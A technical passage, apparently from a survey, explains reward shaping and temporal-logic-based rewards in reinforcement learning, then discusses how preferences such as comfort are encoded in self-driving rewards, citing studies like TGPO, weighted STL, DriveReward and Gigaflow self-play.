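One remedy is to add reward for moving in the right direction, but this can change which policy is best. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forwards then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forwards and back. In a long enough episode, repeating this earns more than reaching the goal. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a bicycle controller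 for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

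F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. If the potentials along the bicycle's path are 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ is 1, a step forwards still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3, so going forwards and back leaves the bicycle with only its ordinary loss of 2 points.

Over a whole episode of N steps, almost all the potentials cancel. Step 0 adds γΦ(s₁), and step 1, discounted once, subtracts γΦ(s₁) again. Only the two ends of the sum remain:

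shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so it can't affect Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return from a given state then changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Ng and colleagues proved that this holds for any rules that determine how actions lead to new states. Klassen points out in lecture slides that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal, which matters because algorithms rarely find the exact optimum.

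No other kind of added reward has this property in general. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened this part of the original result by showing that it holds even if the designer knows that some moves between states are impossible, provided different actions could lead to the different possible next states.

The theorem doesn't determine which potential to choose. The ideal potential is the best expected return achievable from each state, because the expected shaped reward is then 0 for the best action and negative for any worse action. But knowing those returns would make learning unnecessary, so in practice designers use a rough estimate.

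Ng and colleagues tested such estimates in a grid world where the robot loses a point per step and each move succeeds 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second task, the robot had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They estimated the time for the whole task and subtracted a fifth of that total for each flag collected. If the direct route to the goal takes 20 steps, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag.

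### Where the episode ends

When a training episode ends, the discounted potential of its final state, γᴺΦ(s_N), can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with a start state of potential 0 and two exit states, each one step away.

| | Exit 1 | Exit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shaped reward at γ = 0.99 | 990 | 109.9 |
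| Shaped reward if both exits have potential 0 | 0 | 100 |

Exit 2 is the right choice, but the shaped reward favours exit 1 whenever 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, that is, for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1).

The theorem would still hold if the final state repeated forever, because each repeat would add γΦ − Φ, and together these terms would exactly cancel the leftover potential. Real training episodes end before this can happen, so Grześ sets the potential to zero in whichever state the episode stops. An earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't work because it leaves the potential of the second-last state in the sum instead.

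The rule also applies when an episode ends in a crash or at a time limit. Suppose the race car's potential is its progress in metres and γ is 1. Without the rule, a car that hits the wall after 20 m gets a total shaping reward of 20, while a car that is still driving safely at 5 m when time runs out gets only 5. The rule reduces both totals to 0, so the crash penalty determines which car scores higher.

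Cipollone and colleagues observe a drawback to this fairness: if the only original reward is at the goal, every episode that misses the goal now has the same return. A robot that gets within a metre of the goal scores no better than one that never leaves the start. The shaping reward still guides an algorithm that learns from individual steps, but only temporarily.

Cipollone and colleagues therefore let the final state keep its potential and train two policies on the same experience. The first policy chooses the actions and learns from the biased reward, while the second learns from the original reward and is the one the designer keeps. They prove that the second policy converges to the best policy for the original task, as long as the algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose. They get the potential by solving a simplified version of the task, such as one that uses a map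 of rooms instead of exact positions.

### Why correct shaping may still not help

A shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still fail to speed up learning. Many algorithms store a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such an algorithm as adding the potential to its initial Q-values. So shaping helps by improving the initial estimates, and how much it helps depends on what they would otherwise have been.

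Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this dependence. If all Q-values start at the same number Q₀, the first update raises an action's Q-value only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)·Q₀

The algorithm then prefers that action the next time it visits the state. Moves to a higher potential, and only those, should pass this test.

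They demonstrated the effect on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the ideal potential. With initial Q-values of 1 or −1, the robot had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With 0 it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, and an initial value very close to 0 solved that problem. (The paper gives this value as 0.01, but its own argument calls for a number slightly below 0.)

Changing the initial Q-values of a neural network is difficult, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state adds b to every reward, and the designer can choose b so that the test works as intended. But final states must keep a potential of zero, so the shift changes the reward for the last step by a different amount. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.99 and initial Q-values of 0, the right shift is b = 1. This lowers the potential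 of every non-final state by 100, so any step that ends the episode earns an extra reward of 100. In a driving task, a crash also ends the episode, so the car may seek out crashes early in training, even though the best policy is unchanged.

Discounting can also give the shaping reward the wrong sign. Suppose the race car's potential is its progress in metres and γ is 0.99. A car at 20 m that drives 0.2 m further gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 20.2 − 20, or −0.002, even though it is moving towards the finish at 2 m/s. If the potential is instead minus the remaining distance, a car with 20 m to go gets about +0.1 for rolling back 10 cm. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids all such errors. They are harmless in the long run because the potentials cancel over the episode, but they can mislead the algorithm early in training, when guidance is most useful.

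Many current systems also change the guidance while the policy learns, for example by using the latest value estimates as the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of such methods. Researchers don't yet know how quickly the guidance can change before learning becomes unstable.

### Robustness as the reward

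Shaping requires someone to design a potential for each task. If the designer has already written the task as a formula, the formula's robustness is an obvious candidate for the reward. Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta did this in 2017 with *truncated linear temporal logic* (TLTL), a language for finite episodes whose formulas have a robustness score. The program records the whole episode, computes the score and uses it as the return.

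Unlike a pass or fail result, the score distinguishes a near miss from a failure by a wide margin. But because "and" takes the minimum, the score reflects only the worst-met requirement. We call this *masking*. For example, a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the walls and visit places A and B in either order, where a visit means coming within 1 m.

| Episode | Wall | A | B | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
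| Stays near the start | 0.4 | −5 | −9 | −9 |
| Visits A safely | 0.3 | 0.5 | −9 | −9 |
| Visits A, scraping a wall | −0.5 | 0.5 | −9 | −9 |
| Approaches B, scraping a wall | −0.5 | −4 | −6 | −6 |

The second robot has done half its task but gets no credit for it. The third gets the same score despite scraping the wall. The fourth gets the best score, although it has violated the safety condition and visited neither place. The algorithm gets no signal to learn to reach A until B is no longer the least satisfied requirement.

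Giving the reward only at the end of an episode adds to the problem. A one-minute episode at ten steps a second contains 600 actions, and the robot gets one number for all of them. If the robot scraped the wall at step 40, nothing in that number links the low score to the steering at step 38. Discounting also weakens the signal, because at the start of the episode, with γ = 0.99, a reward 600 steps away is worth only about 0.2% of its full value.

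#### Paying robustness more often

*Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to give reward earlier. The program can compute the robustness of the episode so far at every step, or over only the last d steps.

Scoring the whole episode so far doesn't work well with "always", because the worst moment keeps the score low for the rest of the episode. A sliding window drops that moment after d steps, but it drops achievements too. Suppose the task is to reach A and then B, and the robot reaches A at step 10 and B at step 60. A 20-step window never contains both visits, so the score stays negative throughout a successful episode. A window suits conditions that the robot can check over a short period, and it must be at least as long as the sequence of events that the formula describes.

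In 2019, Anand Balakrishnan and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh proposed a reward of this kind called *bounded horizon nominal robustness*. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) describes this reward's scores as intermediate approximations of the full robustness.

Liu and colleagues add a large constant reward at every step once the trajectory satisfies the formula. A robot that succeeds earlier collects the constant for longer, so the reward expresses "as soon as possible", which STL can't. Their policies found sufficiently fast trajectories in up to 97% of test cases. They prove that the best policy is a fast one, assuming that the system can remain in a satisfying state once it reaches one. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that can stop at its target, but not for an aircraft that flies through it.

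### Paying for stages

An automaton avoids masking by splitting the task into stages, such as *start*, *halfway*, *done* and *failed* for the robot that has to reach A, then B, while avoiding C. The training program runs the automaton alongside the simulator and gives a reward whenever the robot advances to *halfway* or *done*, so the robot is rewarded as soon as it reaches A, however far away B is.

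Designers need to choose the size of each reward carefully. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.5 for reaching A and another 0.5 for reaching B, and it can choose between two routes. On the first, it always reaches A but reaches B only half the time. On the second, it reaches both places 70% of the time and neither otherwise. Without discounting, the average reward is 0.75 for the first route and 0.7 for the second, so the robot learns the route that completes the task less often.

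Potential-based shaping fixes this. The *halfway* stage has a potential of 0.5, the other stages have 0, and the robot receives the real reward of 1 only for completing the task. A robot that reaches A gets 0.5 in advance and loses it if the episode ends without B. The two routes then earn 0.5 and 0.7, their true success rates. The same method stops a delivery robot from repeatedly picking up and dropping a parcel to collect the pick-up reward. Ng and colleagues' potential for the numbered flags was an early example, with stages they worked out by hand.

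Within a stage, the robot still gets no guidance. If A is a hundred squares away, the robot is as unlikely to reach it by moving at random as it is to reach any other distant goal. Many methods therefore also reward the robot for approaching the next place. STL adds the problem of deciding when the robot should be there.

### Choosing a time for each subgoal

The formula "reach A and reach B within 160 steps" leaves the order and timing open. Before the episode starts, Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), the method of Meng and colleagues, picks specific times, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The formula then becomes a list of subgoals with set times, plus regions to avoid during certain periods.

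The policy receives these times, the clock, the number of subgoals it has completed and a record of any broken constraints. It gets a reward at each step for being close to the current subgoal, 20 points for each subgoal it completes and another 20 for completing all of them without a violation. Once it breaks a constraint, it loses between 1.5 and 3.5 points at every later step, depending on the robot. The formula's robustness is added to the reward at the end of the episode.

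A poor choice of times can make the task impossible, so the program also learns which times are promising. The learning algorithm already trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the return, and TGPO more often samples times for which the critic predicts a high return. Relying on the critic alone lowers the success rate, because its early predictions are poor and it stops the program from trying other times. In a simple simulated task, the success rate was 80% with random times, 54% with times from the critic alone, and 89% with a mixture of random times, times from the critic and the best times found so far.

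Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on five simulated systems with ten formulas each. On a point that moves in a plane, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases, barely ahead of the best older method at 84.1%. The difference was much larger for complicated machines. TGPO succeeded in 86.5% of cases with a quadrotor drone and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, while most of the other methods stayed below 10%. The comparison favoured the other methods, which could keep the most robust of ten attempts at each test, while TGPO got only one attempt.

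They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, again on the moving point.

| What the policy knows | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Time and progress | Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Time and progress | Robustness, constraint penalty | 46.9% |
| Time and progress | The same, plus a bonus per subgoal | 49.8% |
| Time and progress | Robustness, constraint penalty, distance | 84.6% |
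| Time only | Robustness, constraint penalty, distance | 47.5% |
| Neither | Robustness, constraint penalty, distance | 11.4% |
| Time and progress | All terms | 89.0% |

The policy in the first row had all the memory it needed and still failed almost nine times out of ten, which is the clearest evidence that robustness alone is a poor reward. Without the distance term, the bonus for completed subgoals added only about 3 percentage points, which fits the argument that stages alone leave too large a gap between rewards. Memory mattered just as much, since the same detailed reward was nearly useless without it.

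TGPO's reward is not potential-based, so Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. For example, a robot with a penalty of 3 might be able to make its last appointment only by crossing a forbidden region with two steps to go. Counting just the bonus and the penalty, it would gain 20 points and lose 6. TGPO also can't yet handle "or" efficiently, and it can't handle recurring duties such as "always eventually return to the charger". Meng and colleagues tested it on formulas with up to five points in time to choose.

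### Reward machines with clocks

The reward machines of Bozkurt and colleagues can handle recurring deadlines. Each machine's memory is a list of stages with clock readings. Whenever the robot takes on a new obligation, such as returning to the centre within 30 steps, the machine adds an entry with a new clock. At each step, it gives a small reward proportional to the number of current obligations that are on track.

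The machine also grades the tests instead of scoring them as pass or fail. A robot just inside the edge of a target region might count as 60% inside, as if its position were slightly uncertain, and one well inside counts as 100%. The policy therefore gets more reward for leaving a margin, as robustness intended, but a poor score on one requirement no longer hides the scores on the others.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested this on five simulated machines, including a cart-pole and several robot arms. Each machine had to move past a mark on one side, then past a mark on the other, without going too far. The full version of the task added the 30-step deadline for returning to the centre after each visit. The comparison policies used robustness as the reward at every step. They kept track of the past with either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a neural network with its own memory.

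Without the deadline, the reward machine did better on four of the five machines, and the comparison policies did about as well on the fifth. With the deadline, the comparison policies' success rates dropped sharply, while the reward machine's stayed at or near 100%. A version without the softened tests succeeded about as often but with smaller margins. Since the comparison policies differed in both reward and memory, the experiment can't show which difference hurt their performance, though the TGPO results suggest that both did.

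The list of obligations can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues capped it at 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine treats any further obligation as broken.

### A tube to stay inside

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do without memory of the past. Before training, a program turns the formula into a *spatiotemporal tube*, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a round tube, the reward at time t is

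k · (radius of the tube − distance from its centre)

The reward is positive inside the tube, highest at its centre and negative outside. The policy needs only the current state and the time, because the tube's path already contains the order of events and the deadlines.

They trained policies for a simulated spacecraft, a cart-pole and a small wheeled robot. The wheeled robot had to stay in one region from second 15 to second 20, reach another between seconds 33 and 35, and avoid two obstacles. Computing its tube took about a minute, and training took about an hour. The spacecraft stayed within its limit on control effort, which an earlier tube-based controller had exceeded.

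The cart briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12. This does not necessarily violate the formula, since the tube is usually narrower than the formula requires, but it shows a weakness of the reward. The formula is guaranteed to hold only if the cart stays in the tube at every step, but the return adds up the rewards from all steps, so good steps can outweigh a bad one. With a radius of 1 m and k = 1, ten steps at the centre earn 10 points, and a step 2 m outside the tube subtracts only 2. Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that such an excursion could cause a collision and leave formal safety guarantees to future work. They compare their method with others by features and give no success rates, so it is too early to say whether it works better than TGPO or reward machines.

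A tube also commits the robot to one way of doing the task. If something blocks the way to A, a TGPO policy can try a different set of times, but a policy trained on a tube has learned only to follow that tube.

### Goals without a deadline

Some goals have no time limit. The formula "eventually reach the goal" ranks policies only by how likely they are to succeed, but a discounted reward also favours speed. Suppose one route reaches the goal in 10 steps 60% of the time, and another always reaches it but takes 100 steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the first route is worth 0.54 and the second 0.37, so the algorithm learns the first route even though it fails 40% of the time.

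Bozkurt and colleagues build on a scheme that uses two discount factors. While the task is in order, the machine gives a small reward r per step and uses a discount factor of 1 − r. At all other times it gives no reward and uses a discount factor of 1 − r². A trajectory that stays in order forever has a total return of 1, and waiting reduces the return very little. With r = 0.01, the two routes have returns of 0.60 and 0.99, close to their true success rates. In their experiments, however, they used 0.99 for both discount factors, so the returns did not match the success rates this closely.

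No fixed r works for every task. Suppose a robot is waiting at a door that opens with a probability of one in a million at each step. The robot is certain to get through if it waits long enough. But with r = 0.01, waiting is worth only about 0.01, so the algorithm would choose a gamble that succeeds at once with a probability of 5% and otherwise fails for good. A smaller r solves the problem for this door but not for one that opens a thousand times less often. To choose r, the designer would have to know the probabilities that the robot is supposed to learn.

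This difficulty affects all learning methods, not just those that use discounts. Suppose there are two doors, one that opens with a probability of one in a million per step and one that never opens, and the robot must commit to one of them. It is certain to succeed if it picks the first and certain to fail if it picks the second. After 10,000 steps at each door, there is a 99% chance that the robot has seen neither open, in which case it can only guess. More practice doesn't remove the problem, because for any fixed number of steps, a door could open so rarely that the robot would probably miss it.

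In 2022, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved a general version of this result for linear temporal logic (LTL). They showed that only formulas that can be decided true or false within a fixed number of steps allow a designer to know in advance how much practice is enough. Enough here means that, with, say, 95% confidence, the learned policy's success rate is within 5 percentage points of the best possible. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is such a formula, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always avoid the wall" are not. Rajeev Alur and colleagues reached a similar negative conclusion.

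A deadline removes the problem because it makes very rare events unimportant. Within 100 steps, the door opens with a probability of at most 0.01%, so choosing the wrong door hardly changes the success rate. The result therefore doesn't apply to formulas in metric or signal temporal logic whose time intervals are all finite, or to formulas about finite episodes of a fixed maximum length. It also doesn't apply to discounted versions of LTL, for the same reason, since they give less credit the later something happens.

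Either way, the designer has changed the requirement. "Always eventually return to the charger" might become "for the next eight hours, return to the charger at least every ten minutes". For most machines, the new requirement is closer to what the designer wanted, but longer deadlines still require more practice.

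## How can preferences enter without acting as rules?

A preference should help a policy choose between acceptable ways of doing the task, without making any of them count as a failure. To encode one, a designer needs a quantity to measure, a way to turn it into a score, and a weight relative to the rest of the reward. Comfort, the most common preference in driving, has no standard choice for any of the three.

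### Measuring comfort

Most driving rewards with a comfort term measure acceleration, jerk or steering. Passengers feel acceleration along the car's length when it brakes and sideways when it turns. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, and is high when the brakes come on abruptly, even if the braking is mild. The steering rate is how fast the front wheels change angle.

Sideways acceleration, steering angle and jerk can't replace one another. Sideways acceleration is the speed squared divided by the radius of the bend, so in a bend with a 25 m radius it is 4 m/s² at 10 m/s but only 1 m/s² at 5 m/s. The wheels are at about the same angle in both cases, so a limit on the steering angle, like the race car's, doesn't distinguish the two rides. Jerk captures sudden changes in acceleration but is sensitive to measurement errors. At ten steps a second, an error of 0.1 m/s²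 in one acceleration reading changes the calculated jerk by 1 m/s³.

Abouelazm and colleagues found an industry standard for ride comfort, but it is impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing because it measures vibrations in the passenger's spine and depends on age, height and length of exposure. The most complete definition they found for self-driving cars covers acceleration, jerk and right of way but leaves out the steering rate, and none of the rewards they reviewed implemented the full definition.

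### Three ways to score the same ride

Suppose the comfort limit is an acceleration of 3 m/s² in either direction. A designer can count the steps over the limit, add up a continuous penalty such as the square of the acceleration, or take the share of the episode's steps within the limit, as "encourage" does. The table applies all three to a one-second ride of ten steps and some variations on it. The acceleration is 0 in any step not mentioned.

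| Ride | Steps over the limit | Sum of squares | Share within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 m/s² for one step | 1 | 36 | 90% |
| −3.1 m/s² for one step | 1 | 9.6 | 90% |
| −3 m/s² for four steps | 0 | 36 | 100% |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 m/s² | 0 | 36 | 100% |
| −6 m/s² for one step, then an extra second of steady driving | 1 | 36 | 95% |

A hard jolt affects the count and the share no more than one that barely exceeds the limit. The sum of squares distinguishes the two, but the hard jolt adds as much to it as four steps of firm braking. The share also improves when the ride gets longer, so a car could raise it by driving slowly at the end.

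None of the three distinguishes steady braking from lurching back and forth, because they ignore the order of the steps. The sum of squared jerk does, at 1,800 for the steady braking and 12,600 for the lurching.

The choice of penalty also affects how a car brakes when it has to exceed the limit. A car at 20 m/s with 50 m to stop can brake at 4 m/s² for 50 steps, or wait and brake at 8 m/s² for 25 steps. Counting the steps over the limit favours the harder stop because it takes fewer steps. A penalty proportional to the acceleration is the same for both, because both stops lose the same speed. The sum of squares correctly favours the gentler stop, with 800 against 1,600 for the harder one. But it also penalises accelerations too small for anyone to notice, so a car scores best by staying parked. Squaring only the excess over 3 m/s² avoids this problem and still favours the gentler stop.

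Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used the count to train simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each step above 3 m/s² subtracts up to 0.01 from the reward, and reaching a waypoint adds 0.25, so at the maximum penalty 25 harsh steps cancel out one waypoint. The cars choose between accelerations of 0, 1.33, 2.67 and 4 m/s² in either direction, so when a car drives straight, the comfort term penalizes only the 4 m/s² setting.

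### Weights set by hand

The designer sets the 0.01 weight by hand and has to guess how much progress a smooth ride is worth. Applying preferences only after removing the unsafe options can limit the damage from a bad guess.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving*, did this for a motorway planner. Their program first lists the manoeuvres that reach the goal and keep the RSS safe distances. It then scores the remaining ones:

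score = w₁ · efficiency + w₂ · preference + w₃ · consistency

Efficiency is minus the number of steps in the manoeuvre, and consistency is the overlap with the previous plan. Each preference is a logical formula with a whole number attached. For example, "hates overtaking on the right" adds −1 to the score of any manoeuvre that overtakes on the right. If the weights on efficiency and preferences, w₁ and w₂, are equal and consistency is ignored, the car will take at most one extra step to avoid overtaking on the right.

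No number a passenger enters can make the car choose a manoeuvre the program has already rejected. But the safety check assumes that other cars stay in their lanes and keep their distances unless a separate module predicts otherwise. The team also had to tune the three weights by experiment.

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids hand-tuning by inferring the weights from recordings of expert drivers. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, it needs a lot of computing power and varied data.

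### Weights fitted to people's choices

Most passengers can't say what w₂ should be, but they can say which of two rides they prefer. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) fits the weights to such choices using *weighted STL*. The designer writes the traffic rule as an ordinary STL formula, and the method attaches a positive weight to each part and each time step. The program multiplies each part's robustness by its weight and then combines the results as before, so "and" takes the smaller of w₁r₁ and w₂r₂.

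For example, suppose a rule requires a car to stay at least 0.5 m from a wall and below a speed limit. The table shows the margin by which each of three rides meets each condition.

| Ride | Wall margin (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Equal weights of 1 | Weights 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, near the wall | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fast, far from the wall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Very slow, too near the wall | −0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

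With equal weights, the fast ride scores higher. Lowering the speed weight to 0.1 can represent a passenger who prefers the slow one. The lower weight can give speed more influence on the score, because "and" takes the minimum and a smaller positive margin is more likely to be that minimum.

No positive weights can rank the third ride above the other two. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a number's sign. The smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, and the larger is positive if at least one is, so the weights don't change the sign of an "and", "or", "always" or "eventually" either. The weighted score of the whole formula therefore has the same sign as the unweighted score, and any ride that violates the rule scores below any ride that satisfies it with a positive margin.

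The method then looks for weights that put as many pairs as possible in the order the person chose. Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same number leaves the order unchanged, so the method only needs to search between 0 and 1. The simplest version draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best.

#### The study

*A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, a draft by Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, gives detailed results for two simulated scenarios with four participants each. (The published version describes a pilot study with eight.) In one, a car approached a stop sign, and in the other, a pedestrian was crossing the road. Each participant saw 50 pairs of lawful trajectories and chose one from each pair. For each of ten random splits, the team fitted the weights to 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15.

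They compared weighted STL with two standard methods: a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the probability of each choice from a weighted sum of features, and a support vector machine, a type of classifier. They also tested whether each method would choose a lawful trajectory over one that broke the stop-sign rule.

| Test | Weighted STL | Bradley-Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
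| Predicts new choices, stop sign | 71% | 58% | 66% |
| Predicts new choices, pedestrian | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Chooses the lawful trajectory, trained on lawful pairs only | 100% | 17% | 15% |
| The same, with 50 unlawful examples added to training | 100% | 94% | 98% |

With so few people and pairs, the differences in the pedestrian scenario mean little. The third row is more striking because both standard methods chose the unlawful trajectory more than 80% of the time. They had learned people's preferences about lawful driving, but nothing in their training showed that running a stop sign is worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only weighted STL was given the rule. Its 100% result follows from the proof and would have been the same with random weights.

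Karagulle and colleagues mention drivers who prefer a rolling stop, which is illegal. If a participant chose one, no weights could reproduce that choice, so the method would get the pair wrong. They also found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants, which limits how many weights a study can fit reliably.

The guarantee covers only what the formula mentions, and it applies to single trajectories. Averaging over episodes removes it, as it did for Berducci and colleagues' evaluation score. The method is therefore better suited to a planner that compares individual trajectories than to a learning algorithm that maximises an average.

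Random search may also miss the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) find them exactly in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*. They take logarithms to turn the products of weights and margins into sums that a standard solver can handle. Logarithms need positive numbers, so they first remove every part of the formula whose sign differs from that of the whole, since those parts can't affect the result. The new version also learns from rankings and demonstrations, and they tried it on robot navigation and Formula 1 race data.

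### A reward model for driving

A *reward model* is a neural network that predicts how good a behaviour is, so that a training program can use the prediction as a reward. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, presents one for driving. The model receives an image from the front camera, the navigation command, the car's speed and acceleration, and a proposed trajectory. It writes a short assessment and then predicts seven scores: avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort, following the command, and legality.

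People supplied very few of the judgements the model learned from. A simulator calculated the first five scores, and a distance rule set the sixth. A larger AI model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, judged legality, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The trajectories came from recorded drives, planning programs and a library of other trajectories, so that the data would include bad driving. The paper gives the dataset's size as 200,000 samples in one place and 300,000 in another.

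Chen and colleagues argue that driving has explicit measures of quality, so a reward model learned from preferences alone is not enough. The drawback is that the comfort score comes from a fixed benchmark formula, not from people rating how the ride felt. The score is 1 for almost every trajectory in the data, so the team left it out of their test of the model. In that test, the model was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about staying on the road 81.2%.

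To train driving policies, they combined five of the scores:

reward = N · D · (5E + 5T + 2C) / 12

N stands for avoiding collisions, D for staying on the road, E for progress, T for time to collision and C for comfort. If every score is between 0 and 1, a completely uncomfortable ride loses at most a sixth of the reward. The table shows the effect on one policy in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test.

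| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, same reward calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| The same, plus predicted scores for commands and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The reward model clearly improved the driving, though less than the exact calculation did. Comfort fell by more than half, even though it was part of the reward. The exact calculation reduced comfort even further, so poor predictions of comfort can't be the main reason. Comfort's low weight probably contributed, and in the last row that weight falls from a sixth to an eighth. The two benchmarks also seem to measure different things. In NAVSIM, the benchmark that supplied the comfort formula, all the policies scored at least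 99.8% for comfort, which leaves almost nothing to learn from.

In another test, the model chose among four trajectories from a policy that already drove well. This raised the overall score from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best trajectory would have raised it to 93.0. The chosen trajectories made more progress but were slightly less safe. So the model is more useful for correcting poor driving than for choosing between good trajectories, where preferences matter most.

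### One network, many styles

A designer can also leave the choice of weights until after training. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the terms of the reward, such as progress and comfort. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random weight for each term and gives the weights to the policy along with the state:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, action = π(state, w₁, w₂, …)

The policy learns to drive smoothly when the comfort weight is high and to hurry when it is low. After training, a user can change the style by changing the inputs.

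*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, uses random reward weights to train a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow. In *self-play*, the same policy controls every vehicle in a simulation, so it learns among copies of itself. The random weights make the copies behave differently, from cautious drivers to a few that drive against the traffic. A vehicle can't see the others' weights, so it has to cope with unexpected behaviour. The comfort term penalises acceleration and jerk beyond set limits, and varying its weight produces drivers that range from fairly smooth to practically indifferent to comfort.

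The networks have only six million parameters in total and drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in training. With less random noise and weights that favoured safety, the simulated cars then averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Several 2026 projects use the same technique, including *TerraTransfer* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*.

Giving the weights to the network doesn't ensure that it uses them. Sisask and colleagues, who partly reproduced Gigaflow, checked this for three of theirs:

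- **Lane position.** Each car had its own preferred distance from the lane centre, up to 30 cm to either side. The cars drove close to it, except near the largest values, where the road edge may have left too little room.
- **Leaving the road.** Cars with a very low penalty left the road more often, but above a weight of 0.25 a higher one made no difference.
- **Collisions.** Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. With weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, only about 19% of pairs would include such a car.

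Changing a weight can therefore shift behavior gradually over one part of its range and have no effect over another. The paper does not report the same check for comfort.

The collision result also shows why a passenger shouldn't control every weight. Lowering Gigaflow's red-light weight makes its policy more likely to run red lights, which is useful for simulating reckless traffic but not as an option in a car. In *CounterPlay* (2026), the cautious, normal and aggressive profiles change only the style weights, while the destination, required arrival speed and deadline stay fixed. The policy still maximises a weighted sum, however, so a high enough weight on speed or comfort could outweigh safety.

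### Preference or hint?

Many driving rewards include a term for staying near the lane centre. The term may express what passengers want, or it may only help the policy learn to drive.

Lane position can count as a preference because people notice it. A car that hugs the edge can feel unsafe even if it never touches anything, and other drivers find a centred car easier to predict. Sisask and colleagues treat lane position as a matter of taste by giving each simulated driver a different preferred position and a different weight for keeping to it. By their formula, driving 1 m off the preferred line for five seconds reduces the reward by about 0.13 for the driver with the highest weight, half the reward for a waypoint, and by about 0.001 for the driver with the lowest.

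A reward term for staying near the lane centre is mostly a stand-in for not hitting things and going the right way. It gives an untrained policy feedback at every step, long before the policy can reach a destination. Once the policy can drive, the term may get in the way, for example when the car should move over to give a cyclist room. Designers do include some terms partly to help the policy learn. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their reward for forward speed makes early learning faster, although it also helps the cars avoid gridlock.

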